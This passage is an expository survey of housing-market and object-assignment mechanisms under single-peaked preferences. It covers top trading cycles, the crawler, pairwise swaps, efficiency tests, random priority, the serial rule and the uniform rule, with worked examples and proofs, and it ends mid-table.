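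Students were truthful most often under static TTC throughout, but its lead over the gradual crawler was significant in only one of the two kinds of test. About a third of the students' attempts that started in the right direction under the gradual crawler later included a mistake. The comparison is itself biased, because a gradual procedure gives people more opportunities to make a mistake, and a form that accepts only single-peaked rankings rules out many false reports. Later mistakes also seem to have done less harm, since the gradual crawler was still the most efficient procedure.

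Under every procedure, students ended up with a worse object than they started with in less than 1 per cent of cases. The differences between procedures were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The rule alone can't explain the gradual crawler's success, because the static crawler did much worse. Spreading the choices over several stages isn't enough either, since the gradual TTC had the lowest efficiency. Chernulich and colleagues also consider whether students learned from failed requests. Both gradual procedures told a student when someone else had received the object she had asked for, yet one performed best and the other worst. A recent measure of strategic complexity doesn't explain the results either, because both gradual procedures score 5 on it and both static ones score 15.

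Obvious strategy-proofness could explain these results, but the comparisons don't isolate its effect, because the gradual crawler also offers fewer options at each step and lets people stop where they are. In a different setting, where people share a limited supply, Brown, Stephenson and Velez found in 2026 that an obviously strategy-proof procedure did no better than asking for preferences directly.

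The experiment also does not show which rule would give people better outcomes when TTC and the crawler produce different truthful allocations. It measured how much mistakes worsened outcomes under each procedure, but the two rules' truthful allocations were the same in all 20 situations.

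## Can owners trade efficiently without clearing the whole market at once?

Top trading cycles (TTC) and the crawler both need an organiser who collects everyone's wishes and can arrange trades among many owners at once. Owners could instead meet in pairs and swap whenever both gain, until no such swap is left. If people may rank the houses in any order, this can stop too early, as it does when three owners want each other's houses in a cycle and rank their own second:

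| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| Owner of $b$ | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| Owner of $c$ | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |

No two of them will swap, although a three-way trade would give all three their favourite.

Swaps between pairs of owners reach an efficient allocation less often in larger markets. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, gave simulated owners random rankings and let them meet in random pairs to swap. The swaps ended at an efficient allocation about 75 per cent of the time with ten owners, about half the time with fourteen, and almost never with thirty or more.

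### Why swaps are enough on a line

In the example, somebody ranks each house last, which cannot happen if the three rankings are single-peaked on a shared order. Damamme and colleagues proved that with single-peaked preferences, mutually beneficial swaps between pairs always end at an efficient allocation, whichever pairs meet first. Their proof uses induction on the number of people in a trade, but a shorter proof is to find a mutually beneficial swap directly in any inefficient allocation.

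If an allocation is inefficient, some group of owners could all gain by trading in a cycle. The holder of the cycle's lowest house on the line would move up, and the holder of its highest house would move down. So the cycle contains two houses $x < y$, with none of its other houses between them, such that the holder of $x$ would move up and the holder of $y$ would move down.

The holder of $x$ would get either $y$ or some house $z$ beyond $y$. If she would get $y$, she prefers it to $x$. If she would get $z$, she prefers $z$ to $x$. In a single-peaked ranking, $y$ can't be worse than both $x$ and $z$ because it lies between them, so she must prefer $y$ to $x$. By the same argument, the holder of $y$ prefers $x$. Both would gain by swapping, so an allocation at which no pair wants to swap must be efficient.

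The swapping must also end. Each swap moves both owners up at least one place in their own rankings, and $n$ owners can climb at most $n(n-1)$ places in total. They can therefore make at most $n(n-1)/2$ swaps, or 45 for ten owners.

So pair efficiency, which Ekici used to weaken the axioms behind TTC, is the same as efficiency on this domain. The owners don't have to know the reference order, or even that there is one, because only the proof uses it, whereas the crawler needs the order to run. Spare houses complicate this, though, because nobody can swap with an empty house.

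*Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* shows that the guarantee fails on any domain that contains all the single-peaked rankings and at least one other. With three houses, adding the ranking 3 1 2 is enough. If owners 1, 2 and 3 rank the houses 3 1 2, 1 2 3 and 2 3 1, they are stuck in the same way as the owners of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Domains that leave out some single-peaked rankings may still work, and the single-dipped domain is one of them. Suppose no pair wants to swap, but some larger group could trade so that all gain. In the smallest such group, each member must rank her own house above all the others in the trade except the one she would get, or a smaller group could trade. So each member would get her favourite of the group's houses, and no two members would have the same favourite. But with single-dipped preferences, only the two end houses of any set can be favourites,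 so the group cannot have three or more members.

### Who meets first

Free swapping doesn't settle which efficient allocation the owners reach. Suppose that owner 1 ranks three houses 2 3 1, and that owners 2 and 3 both rank them 1 2 3. Owner 1 likes her own house least and will swap with either of the others:

| | Owner 1 gets | Owner 2 gets | Owner 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 meets owner 2 first | house 2 (best) | house 1 (best) | house 3 (worst) |
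| Owner 1 meets owner 3 first | house 3 (second) | house 2 (second) | house 1 (best) |

No further swap is possible in either case. TTC and the crawler both select the first allocation. A third allocation, which gives house 3 to owner 1, house 1 to owner 2 and house 2 to owner 3, is also efficient and individually rational, but no sequence of beneficial swaps leads to it.

Swaps can always reach the TTC outcome, and the crawler's too. The owners in a trading cycle can all have their favourites at once, so giving each of them their favourite is the only efficient allocation among them, and they must reach it if they swap only with each other. But somebody would first have to work out the cycles and tell people whom to meet, so the market would still need an organiser.

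The order in which owners meet to swap can greatly affect how well the worst-off owner does. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* constructs large markets in which one sequence of swaps leaves someone with their last choice, while another sequence from the same starting allocation gives everyone their first or second choice.

The average is better protected. When no pair wants to swap, at least one owner in every pair ranks the other's house below her own. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the average owner has at least

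$$\frac{n-1}{2}$$

houses below the one she holds. With ten owners, the average place is 5.5 or better. If a favourite scores $n$ points and a last choice one, Damamme and colleagues conclude from this that swaps always achieve at least about half of the highest possible total. TTC and the crawler guarantee no more than that, even on the single-peaked domain. The loss comes from respecting ownership, since owners who start at an efficient allocation can't move without making someone worse off, however poor the average is.

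### Simulated markets

These worst cases seem to be rare. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* reports simulations with 2 to 60 owners and 1,000 random markets of each size. One set of simulations made all single-peaked rankings equally likely, and the other made all peaks equally likely. On average, swaps achieved more than 90 per cent of the best possible score in the first set and more than 96 per cent in the second, even though the best possible score was calculated without regard to ownership. The method of pairing people made little difference. Swaps scored slightly better than TTC and the crawler, and also allowing trades among three owners made no significant difference.

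The results varied more for the worst-off owner. She did better under random meetings than under TTC or the crawler. When all peaks were equally likely, most ways of pairing owners gave the worst-off owner about half the highest possible score for that position. Letting the worst-off owners look for swaps first came close to that maximum, but this requires an organiser who knows how owners rank the houses they currently hold, and owners would then have a reason to exaggerate their complaints.

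TTC needed the fewest moves in total, counting one for each owner in each trade. The crawler needed the most, and swaps were in between. But TTC and the crawler sometimes needed very large trades. The researchers fitted a straight line to the size of the largest trade, and for sixty owners it gives these numbers of participants:

| | All rankings equally likely | All peaks equally likely |
|---|---|---|
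| TTC | 14 | 26 |
| Crawler | 16 | 36 |

If one person withdraws from a trade among 26 people, the whole trade may collapse, whereas a failed swap affects only two. Swapping is therefore attractive when trades are likely to fall through and each swap is easy to carry out. It is less attractive when people would have to move house several times, unless they agree on all the swaps before anyone moves.

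The simulated owners accepted every swap that improved their position and refused all others. Real owners may not be so straightforward.

### Accepting a worse house on purpose

An owner can sometimes gain by accepting a swap that temporarily makes her worse off. Suppose that owners 1 and 3 both rank the houses 2, 3, 1 from best to worst, and owner 2 ranks them 1, 2, 3. If everyone accepts only swaps that make them better off, owners 1 and 2 swap, and owner 3 keeps house 3, her second choice.

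Now let owners 1 and 3 meet first. Owner 3 can offer to take house 1, which she likes least, and owner 1 will accept house 3 in return. Owner 2 wants house 1, so when he and owner 3 meet, she trades it for house 2, her favourite, and owner 1 is left with house 3. Her first trade is a gamble, because she would be unable to get rid of house 1 if owner 2 preferred his own house. Even so, the possibility of such a gain means that free swapping isn't strategy-proof.

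*Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* concludes that no procedure that picks pairs without looking at their preferences is both efficient and strategy-proof. The first pair it picks could be in the position of owners 1 and 3, and the manipulation then works as long as every pair eventually gets a chance to swap. If some pair never does, the result can be inefficient, since those two may be the only people who want to trade.

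The proof doesn't rule out procedures that choose pairs according to preferences. An organiser who collects everyone's ranking can carry out the crawler as a series of swaps between neighbours. Owners then have no reason to lie and don't need long trading cycles, but they can't achieve this by meeting at random.

### Checking whether any gains remain

After a round of swaps, owners may want to know whether any beneficial trades remain. Asking every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ questions, or 1,770 for sixty owners. In *An Optimal Procedure to Check Pareto-Optimality in House Markets with Single-Peaked Preferences*, Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2020) designed a much quicker test, called the Diver, which requires the reference order. The organiser starts at the smallest house and moves up the order, asking each holder whether she would like to keep her house, move to a larger remaining one or move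 to a smaller one.

- If she wants a larger house, she waits, and the organiser goes on to the next holder.
- If she wants a smaller house, the organiser stops, because the allocation is inefficient.
- If she wants to keep her house, she leaves with it. The organiser then turns back to the nearest waiting owner and asks whether she prefers the next larger remaining house to her own. If she doesn't, she leaves with her own house too, and the organiser asks the next waiting owner down. As soon as one of them says yes, or nobody is waiting, the walk continues from where it broke off.

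If everyone leaves, the allocation is efficient. Here is a run with five houses:

| House | Holder's ranking | Answer | Waiting owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 | keep | nobody is waiting |
| 2 | 3 2 1 4 5 | larger | holder of 2 starts to wait |
| 3 | 4 5 3 2 1 | larger | holder of 3 starts to wait |
| 4 | 4 3 2 1 5 | keep | holder of 3 would still like house 5 |
| 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 | keep | holders of 3 and 2 have nothing larger to hope for, and leave |

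If the holder of house 5 ranked the houses 1 2 3 4 5 instead, she would ask for a smaller one and the test would end. She and the holder of house 3 would both gain by swapping. Whenever the test gives a negative result, the person who asked for a smaller house and the nearest waiting owner below her can make the same kind of swap.

The positive result holds because each owner leaves with the best of the remaining houses, as if people were choosing in turn. This is also true of an owner who waited. She wanted a larger house earlier, so every smaller one is worse than her own. Once the next larger house is also worse, single-peakedness implies that all the larger ones are worse too.

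The crawler could serve as a test too, since it leaves an efficient allocation unchanged. But it returns to the smallest house after every departure, whereas the Diver turns back only as far as it must. Beynier and colleagues measure the difference in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers that the owners have to give. Under the Diver, the main question has three possible answers and takes two bits, which makes $2n$. On the way back, each "no" removes an owner and each "yes" ends the retreat, so there are at most $n$ of each. The total is at most $4n$, or 240 bits for sixty owners. The corresponding limit for the crawler is

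$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + n\log_2 n,$$

or about 2,200 bits.

No test can do much better than the Diver, because any test must question at least $n-1$ owners. Otherwise, two owners who haven't answered might want each other's houses. When every ranking is possible, the known tests take time proportional to $n^2$. *Assigning agents to a line* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2012) had already given a test for agents who want to be as close as possible to a preferred slot, a narrower assumption than single-peakedness.

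### A market that never closes

Both the Diver and the swap theorem assume that all the owners are present. In a hospital, doctors who want to exchange shifts this week may need a colleague who joins the rota next month. Bade models this as a shift exchange problem, a housing market with an endless stream of agents whose times in the market overlap. If agents may rank the shifts in any order, no efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule is guaranteed to settle even one agent in finite time.

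A simple example shows why waiting can be unavoidable. Each worker's number is the day of their shift. Odd-numbered workers want the shift two days after their own, and even-numbered workers want the shift two days before, except that worker 2 wants shift 1. Everyone would rather keep their own shift than take any shift other than the one they want.

If the pattern continues for ever, all the workers can have their favourite shifts. But if some later odd-numbered worker wants to keep her shift, the worker two days before her can't move, nor can the one two days before him, and so on back to worker 1. Since worker 1 keeps shift 1, worker 2 can't have it, so worker 4 can't have shift 2, and so on through the even-numbered workers. An organiser who moves anyone now may have to break a promise later, while one who tells them to stay may miss a trade that would have helped everybody. The organiser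 therefore can't finalise anyone's shift while the pattern lasts, even though nobody wants a shift more than two days away.

*Open-ended matching with and without markets* (Bade and Mandler, 2022) extends TTC to markets with endless arrivals, and the resulting rule is still efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Pointing may not produce a cycle in these markets. If every worker wants the next day's shift, for example, the pointing goes on for ever. The rule therefore also lets endless chains of workers leave together, and it may need infinitely many rounds.

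The core can also be empty. Suppose that workers 1 and 2 both want shift 3, and that each later worker wants the next day's shift. Worker 1 and all the workers from 3 onwards could trade among themselves so that each gets their favourite shift. Worker 2 could do the same with those later workers. Only one of workers 1 and 2 can have shift 3, so under any allocation at least one of these groups can object.

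Bade reports that, with single-peaked preferences, a version of the crawler is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, and settles each agent within a finite period around that agent's original shift. In the pattern with odd and even workers, worker 1 wants shift 3, so she must now prefer shift 2 to her own. Worker 2 wants shift 1, so the two can swap at once, without waiting to hear from anyone else.

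Workers 3 and 4 also want to move towards each other, and they swap as soon as both are present. Worker 4 now has shift 3 and wants shift 2, which worker 1 holds, so workers 1 and 4 swap. Workers 1, 2 and 4 then have their favourite shifts and can leave, whatever later arrivals want. Worker 3, who now has shift 4, gets her favourite, shift 5, through two more swaps once workers 5 and 6 arrive.

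## Can objects be assigned fairly by lottery?

Trading rules assume that agents already own the objects. When nobody owns them yet and two agents want the same one, every allocation disappoints at least one of the two, and without money the organiser can't compensate the loser. A lottery can at least give both the same chance. The usual lottery is random priority, in which the organiser draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and each agent in turn takes their favourite remaining object.

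Random priority is strategy-proof because a queue is strategy-proof in any order, and the allocation is efficient whatever order is drawn. But the lottery itself can be wasteful, because a different lottery could give everybody better chances. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, showed that with four or more agents, no lottery rule can avoid this waste, be strategy-proof and treat equals equally. Single-peaked preferences remove this conflict when agents share identical units, but not when the objects differ.

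### Comparing lotteries

A lottery gives each agent a chance of receiving each object. We can write these chances in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object, where every row and column adds up to one. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that every such table comes from some lottery over whole allocations. The organiser can therefore choose the chances first and then find a lottery that produces them.

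A ranking doesn't always tell us which of two lotteries a person prefers. If a driver ranks four parking spaces $a\,b\,c\,d$, she may or may not prefer an even chance of $a$ or $c$ to getting $b$ for certain. But she surely prefers an even chance of $a$ or $b$ to an even chance of $b$ or $c$. Stochastic dominance covers the clear cases. Lottery $p_i$ dominates lottery $q_i$ for agent $i$ if

$$\sum_{y\,R_i\,x} p_i(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{y\,R_i\,x} q_i(y) \quad \text{for every object } x,$$

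where $p_i(y)$ is the chance of object $y$ and the sums run over all objects at least as good as $x$. So $p_i$ must offer at least as good a chance of the favourite, of one of the top two, of one of the top three, and so on. This is the same as requiring that $p_i$ have at least as high an expected utility whatever numbers we attach to the objects, provided they respect the ranking, as Ehlers and Klaus (2001), in *Probabilistic Assignments of Identical Indivisible Objects and Uniform Probabilistic Rules*, point out.

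The three requirements in the impossibility theorem are as follows:

- **Equal treatment of equals:** agents with the same ranking have the same chance of each object.
- **Efficiency:** no other table of chances dominates the chosen one for every agent and improves it for at least one.
- **Strategy-proofness:** the lottery an agent gets by telling the truth dominates every lottery she could get by lying, whatever the others report.

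Strategy-proofness is demanding here because an agent must do at least as well by reporting her preferences honestly as by lying, however strongly she prefers some objects to others. A rule can fail this requirement even if lying never produces a clearly better lottery.

### How random priority wastes chances

Suppose the spaces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ lie in that order along a street. Agents 1 and 2 rank them $a\,b\,c\,d$, and agents 3 and 4 rank them $b\,a\,c\,d$. Under random priority, the first two agents in the queue always take $a$ and $b$, the third takes $c$ and the fourth gets $d$.

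Agent 1 gets $a$ if she comes first, or if she comes second behind agent 3 or 4. The chance of this is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. If she comes second behind agent 2, which has a chance of 1/12, she gets $b$. The other agents' chances follow by symmetry, and a better lottery is easy to find:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority: agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
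| Random priority: agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Better lottery: agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Better lottery: agents 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

To carry out the better lottery, the organiser tosses a coin between agents 1 and 2 for $a$ and another between agents 3 and 4 for $b$. A third toss decides which of the two losers gets $c$ and which gets $d$. All four agents gain, because each one's chance of getting their favourite rises by 1/12 and their chance of getting their second choice falls by 1/12.

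No one can see this waste in the result of a single draw. If agent 1 comes first and agent 2 second, agent 2 gets $b$ and would rather have $a$, but agent 1 won't give it up. If agents 3 and 4 come first, one of them gets $a$ and would rather have $b$, but the other won't give it up. The gain comes from trading chances across different draws, which agents can do only before the organiser draws an order.

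Manea (2009) showed that waste like the one-in-twelve chance lost here becomes the norm as the number of objects grows, if agents may rank the objects in any order. The result concerns how often some waste occurs, not how much. Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved in 2010 that random priority becomes equivalent to an efficient rule in large markets with many copies of each type of object. Waste is therefore less of a concern for a university that assigns hundreds of nearly identical rooms than for one that assigns a few offices, all different.

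### An efficient rule that rewards lying

The efficient rule in Che and Kojima's comparison is Bogomolnaia and Moulin's serial rule, which can be described by treating each object as a cake of size one. All agents start eating their favourite cake at the same speed. When a cake is finished, those eating it move on to their favourite of those left. The fraction of a cake that an agent eats is her chance of getting that object.

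In the parking example, agents 1 and 2 finish $a$ at time 1/2, and agents 3 and 4 finish $b$ at the same time. All four then share $c$ and $d$. The rule therefore selects the better lottery in the table. It always gives an efficient lottery and treats equals equally, but it isn't strategy-proof.

To see this, change agent 4's ranking to $b\,c\,a\,d$ and leave the others as they were. If everyone is honest, agent 2 again has a 1/2 chance of $a$ and none of $b$. Suppose she pretends that $b$ is her favourite and $a$ her second choice:

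1. Agents 2, 3 and 4 finish $b$ at time 1/3, so each has a 1/3 chance of it.
2. Agent 4 moves on to $c$, while agents 2 and 3 join agent 1 at $a$, of which 2/3 is left. Each of the three eats another 2/9.
3. Agent 2 now has a chance of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of getting $a$ or $b$, compared with 1/2 if she had been honest.

The lie lowers her chance of $a$ from 1/2 to 2/9, so she benefits from it only if she likes the two spaces almost equally and badly wants to avoid the others. Strategy-proofness requires that honesty be best for her even with those preferences.

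### Why single-peakedness does not help

With three agents, random priority satisfies all three requirements, so the conflict starts at four. Even then, a rule can satisfy any two of them. The serial rule fails only strategy-proofness, random priority fails only efficiency, and a queue in a fixed order fails only equal treatment.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof allowed every ranking, so one might hope to escape the theorem on a smaller domain, as often happens in trade and voting. Kasajima (2013), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible goods with single-peaked preferences*, proved that the impossibility remains. His proof for four agents needs only the three rankings $a\,b\,c\,d$, $b\,a\,c\,d$ and $b\,c\,a\,d$, all single-peaked along the street. It rests on two facts:

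- If an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in her report, her chances of the other objects can't change. For example, $a\,b\,c\,d$ and $b\,a\,c\,d$ have the same top two and the same top three. Strategy-proofness requires that neither report give a better chance of one of the top two than the other, and the same for the top three. So her chances of $c$ and $d$ must stay the same.
- If one agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and another prefers $b$ to $a$, the first can't have a chance of $b$ while the second has a chance of $a$. Otherwise they could exchange some of these chances, and the lottery would be inefficient.

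The argument starts with all four agents reporting $a\,b\,c\,d$. Equal treatment gives each agent a 1/4 chance of each object. If agent 4 switches to $b\,a\,c\,d$, her chances of $c$ and $d$ stay at 1/4 each. Efficiency requires that she have no chance of $a$, so her chance of $b$ is 1/2, and the other three divide the rest equally. Kasajima changes one report at a time in this way to work out every agent's chances at eight profiles.

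The ninth is the profile at which agent 2 could manipulate the serial rule. Each agent's chance of $c$ follows from a profile that the proof has already dealt with:

| | Ranking | Chance of $c$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $a\,b\,c\,d$ | 5/24 | same ranking as agent 2 |
| Agent 2 | $a\,b\,c\,d$ | 5/24 | same chance as if she reported $b\,a\,c\,d$ |
| Agent 3 | $b\,a\,c\,d$ | 1/4 | same chance as if she reported $a\,b\,c\,d$ |
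| Agent 4 | $b\,c\,a\,d$ | 1/4 | has 1/2 of $b$, 1/4 of $d$ and none of $a$ |

These chances add up to 11/12, but they must add up to one because somebody has to get $c$. No rule can therefore satisfy all three requirements.

The 5/24 comes from the profile in which agent 2 reports $b\,a\,c\,d$, like agent 3. In that profile, agent 4 has a 1/3 chance of $b$, a 1/4 chance of $d$ and no chance of $a$, so her chance of $c$ is 5/12. Agent 1 has a 1/6 chance of $c$, the same as if she too reported $b\,a\,c\,d$. Agents 2 and 3 must share the remaining 5/12 of $c$ equally, so each has a 5/24 chance of it.

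For larger markets, Kasajima adds agents who each have a different favourite object farther along the street. An efficient rule must give them these objects, so the first four agents face the same problem as before. The result also holds if there are more objects than agents, or if some agents must go without an object.

Weakening strategy-proofness does not necessarily avoid the conflict. *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) describes a 2020 result by Youngsub Chun and Kiyong Yun, who required only that an agent's total chance of receiving one of her top objects stay the same if she changes her report but keeps the same group of objects at the top. Kasajima's proof uses strategy-proofness only in this form, so the conflict remains on the single-peaked domain even under the weaker requirement.

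### How much agreement is enough?

The impossibility holds even if everyone has the same favourite, so it doesn't depend on the disagreement over whether $a$ or $b$ is better, which seems to cause most of the conflict in Kasajima's proof. Chang and Chun (2016), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences*, proved this for single-peaked preferences with a common peak, using agents who disagree only about the three worst objects. With four spaces and $b$ as everyone's favourite, the rankings are $b\,a\,c\,d$, $b\,c\,a\,d$ and $b\,c\,d\,a$.

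The common peak has to lie between the two ends of the line. If it is at an end, everyone has the same ranking, and giving everyone an equal chance at each object satisfies the three requirements.

Three is also the smallest number of objects that can cause the trouble this way. If people disagree only about the order of the two worst objects, the serial rule gives everyone an equal chance of each of the others. Each person's report then affects only how she divides her remaining chance between the last two, and claiming to prefer the one she likes less can't increase her chance of getting the other. Random priority is still wasteful in this case. *New algorithms for matching problems*, a 2017 paper, uses such a profile as a counterexample for several other lottery procedures: two agents rank the objects $a\,b\,c\,d$ and two rank them $a\,b\,d\,c$. Under random priority, each agent has a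 1/12 chance of getting her last choice, although she could have traded that chance to another agent for a chance of her third choice.

The serial rule is also strategy-proof on some richer domains. Liu (2018), in *Random Assignments on Sequentially Dichotomous Domains*, studies preferences that follow repeated divisions of the objects into two groups. Suppose rooms are in two buildings, and each person ranks all the rooms in one building above all those in the other, with similar divisions inside each building. Then nobody can increase her total chance of a room in her preferred building by misreporting how she ranks the rooms inside it. Agent 2's lie about parking spaces worked because agent 4 ranked $c$ between $b$ and $a$, so the top two spaces, $a$ and $b$, didn't form such a group for everybody.

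In another case, people are assigned appointments, and everyone prefers an earlier slot but has a deadline after which the service is useless. Their preferences then differ only in the deadline. Kasajima reports that the three requirements are compatible in this case and that only the serial rule satisfies all three.

With strict rankings, the serial rule satisfies a weaker form of strategy-proofness, meaning that no agent can lie to get a lottery that dominates the one she would get by telling the truth. It is also envy-free, meaning that each agent's lottery dominates everyone else's according to her own ranking. But Kasajima shows that with four or more agents, no efficient rule has both properties if agents may be indifferent between objects on opposite sides of their peak.

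In his example, agent 1 likes $b$ best, is indifferent between $a$ and $c$, and likes $d$ least. Agents 2 and 3 rank the objects $b\,c\,a\,d$, and agent 4 ranks them $b\,c\,d\,a$. If agent 1 reports her indifference, efficiency and the absence of envy force her chance of $d$ to be 7/36. If she instead reports that she prefers $c$ to $a$, her chance of $d$ falls to 1/6 and her chance of $b$ stays the same, so she gains by misreporting.

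### Drawing endowments and trading

An organiser could also hand out the objects at random and let people trade using the crawler. Tamura and Hosseini proved that, when preferences are single-peaked, this selects each allocation with exactly the same probability as random priority. Everyone therefore has the same chances under both methods, even though the crawler gives priority to neighbours and so might seem to favour people who happen to draw an object near the one they want.

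The same was already known for top trading cycles (TTC). Suppose that agent 1 ranks three houses 3 2 1, and agents 2 and 3 both rank them 1 2 3. Agent 1 always gets house 3, so we need only ask who gets house 1:

| Agents who draw houses 1, 2, 3 | House 1 under the crawler | House 1 under TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | agent 2 | agent 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | agent 3 | agent 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | agent 2 | agent 2 |
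| 2, 3, 1 | agent 2 | agent 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | agent 3 | agent 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | agent 3 | agent 3 |

The two rules give different allocations after the first two draws, but the differences cancel out across the six cases. Agents 2 and 3 each get house 1 in three of them, as they would under random priority.

For the general proof, Tamura and Hosseini match each possible endowment with an order of the agents. They run the crawler and note which agents prefer another agent's object to their own. They place each envied agent ahead of those who envy them, and use positions along the line to decide the rest of the order. Letting the agents choose in this order gives the same allocation as the crawler. Different endowments lead to different orders, and since there are $n!$ of each, every order appears exactly once.

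Bade proved in 2020 that every rule in a large family of generalised trading cycles becomes random priority when the organiser assigns the agents' roles at random. The crawler is outside that family, so the result does not follow from earlier theorems.

When nobody owns the objects, the choice between TTC and the crawler therefore does not affect anyone's prospects. Whether an owner's claim should depend on what she can offer or on how near she lives to a house matters only when people already own objects. An organiser who starts with unowned objects may as well use a queue, which is simpler and just as fair.

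Trading after the draw doesn't remove the waste either. In the parking example, agents 1 and 2 may draw $a$ and $b$, which leaves one of them with $b$. In a different draw, agents 3 and 4 may get these two objects, which leaves one of them with $a$. People can trade only within a single draw, so the 1/12 chances of second choices remain.

Equal treatment of equals is also a modest kind of fairness, because it doesn't protect people whose rankings differ only slightly. Suppose that three agents rank three spaces as follows and the organiser uses random priority:

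| | Ranking | Chance of $a$ | Chance of $b$ | Chance of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $a\,b\,c$ | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | $b\,a\,c$ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | $b\,c\,a$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Agent 2 has a 2/3 chance of avoiding $c$, her last choice, but would have a 5/6 chance with agent 1's lottery. If avoiding $c$ matters most to her, she has reason to envy agent 1. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that when agents may rank the objects in any order, no strategy-proof lottery rule can both prevent such envy and guarantee an efficient allocation after every draw.

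### Sharing identical units

Lotteries work much better when the objects are identical and people care about how many they get. The line now consists of the possible amounts, from none to the whole supply, and each person has an ideal amount. Ehlers and Klaus give the example of professors who must divide a department's courses among themselves. In *Coalitionally Strategy-Proof Rules in Allotment Economies with Homogeneous Indivisible Goods*, Hatsumi and Serizawa (2007) consider a manager who assigns overtime at a fixed wage to staff who want some extra hours but not too many. The manager must assign all the hours, whether the staff want more or fewer in total.

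It helps to start with hours that the manager can divide as finely as she likes. Yves Sprumont showed in 1991 that one rule stands out in this case, the uniform rule, which Jean-Pascal Benassy had used earlier in another context. If the ideal amounts $p_i$ add up to at least the supply, each agent gets

$$\min(p_i, \lambda),$$

and if they add up to less, each gets $\max(p_i, \lambda)$. In both cases, the manager chooses the common bound $\lambda$ so that the shares add up to the supply.

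Suppose there are 5 hours of work, and three workers want 1, 3 and 4 hours. They want 8 hours in total, so there aren't enough. A bound of 2 gives shares of 1, 2 and 2. The first worker gets what she wants, and the other two split the rest equally.

No worker can gain by lying. The third worker would like more than 2 hours, but asking for more than 4 changes nothing, and asking for less than 2 only reduces her share. Dividing the hours in proportion to the requests would give workers a reason to exaggerate. The second worker would then get 5 × 3/8, or just under 2 hours, if she asked for 3, but 2.5 hours if she asked for 5.

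The uniform rule is also efficient. With single-peaked preferences, an allocation is efficient exactly when nobody gets more than her ideal in a shortage and nobody gets less than her ideal in a surplus. Sprumont proved that no other rule for divisible goods is efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous, and that the same is true with no-envy in place of anonymity. Stephen Ching showed in 1994 that equal treatment of equals is enough in place of either condition.

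A manager who wants to treat workers differently has more rules to choose from. In 1997, Salvador Barberà, Matthew Jackson and Alejandro Neme described a large class of sequential allotment rules for divisible goods. Each rule first guarantees every worker a certain amount. In a shortage, workers who want no more than their guarantee get their ideal amount, and what they leave raises the guarantees of the others. This continues until every remaining worker wants more than her guarantee. In a surplus, workers who want at least their guarantee get their ideal amount, and anything they take beyond the guarantee lowers the guarantees of the others.

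Suppose three workers with ideals of 1, 3 and 4 hours share 5 hours, and their guarantees are 3, 1 and 1. The first worker takes 1 hour and leaves 2. The rule may divide these equally, so that the others get 2 each, or give both to the second worker, who then gets her ideal of 3. Equal guarantees and equal division of what people leave produce the uniform rule. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, note that some sequential rules leave nobody worse off than with a given endowment. These rules can therefore respect ownership, as individual rationality requires in trade.

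### When the units cannot be divided

Suppose now that the manager has only 4 hours and has to assign whole hours. The ideals are still 1, 3 and 4, and the bound is 1.5. The first worker gets 1 hour, but the other two can't each get 1.5. Under the randomised uniform rule, a coin toss decides which of them gets 2 hours and which gets 1.

In general, if the bound $\lambda$ lies between the whole numbers $x$ and $x+1$, everyone subject to it gets $x+1$ units with probability $\lambda - x$ and $x$ units otherwise. Hatsumi and Serizawa use Hiroo Sasaki's example, with a supply of 15 units and ideals of 1, 2, 2 and 5, which leaves a surplus of 5. The fourth agent gets their ideal of 5, and the other three must take the remaining 10 units, so the bound is 10/3. Each of them gets 3 units with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3. The organiser can do this by giving each of them 3 units and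 drawing lots for the last one.

These requirements fix each person's chances but allow different ways of running the draw. If four people each want one unit and only two units are available, the organiser may pick two people at random, or toss a coin to choose between the first two people and the last two. Each person has a 1/2 chance either way.

Ehlers and Klaus proved that the randomised uniform rules are the only ones that are efficient, strategy-proof and envy-free, with lotteries compared by stochastic dominance. The waste that random priority caused in the parking example can't occur here, because with identical units a lottery is efficient whenever every possible result of the draw is efficient. In a shortage, no draw gives anyone more than her ideal, so a better lottery for one person would have to raise the average amount she gets. The averages add up to the supply, so somebody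 else's average would fall, and that person would be worse off.

The fairness condition has to be stronger than in the divisible case, however. Random priority among the three workers is also efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous if each takes her ideal number of hours when her turn comes, or whatever is left if that is less. With 4 hours, the two rules treat the workers very differently:

| Worker's ideal | Randomised uniform rule | Random priority |
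|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour for certain | 0 or 1 hour, equally likely |
| 3 hours | 1 or 2 hours, equally likely | 0 or 3 hours, equally likely |
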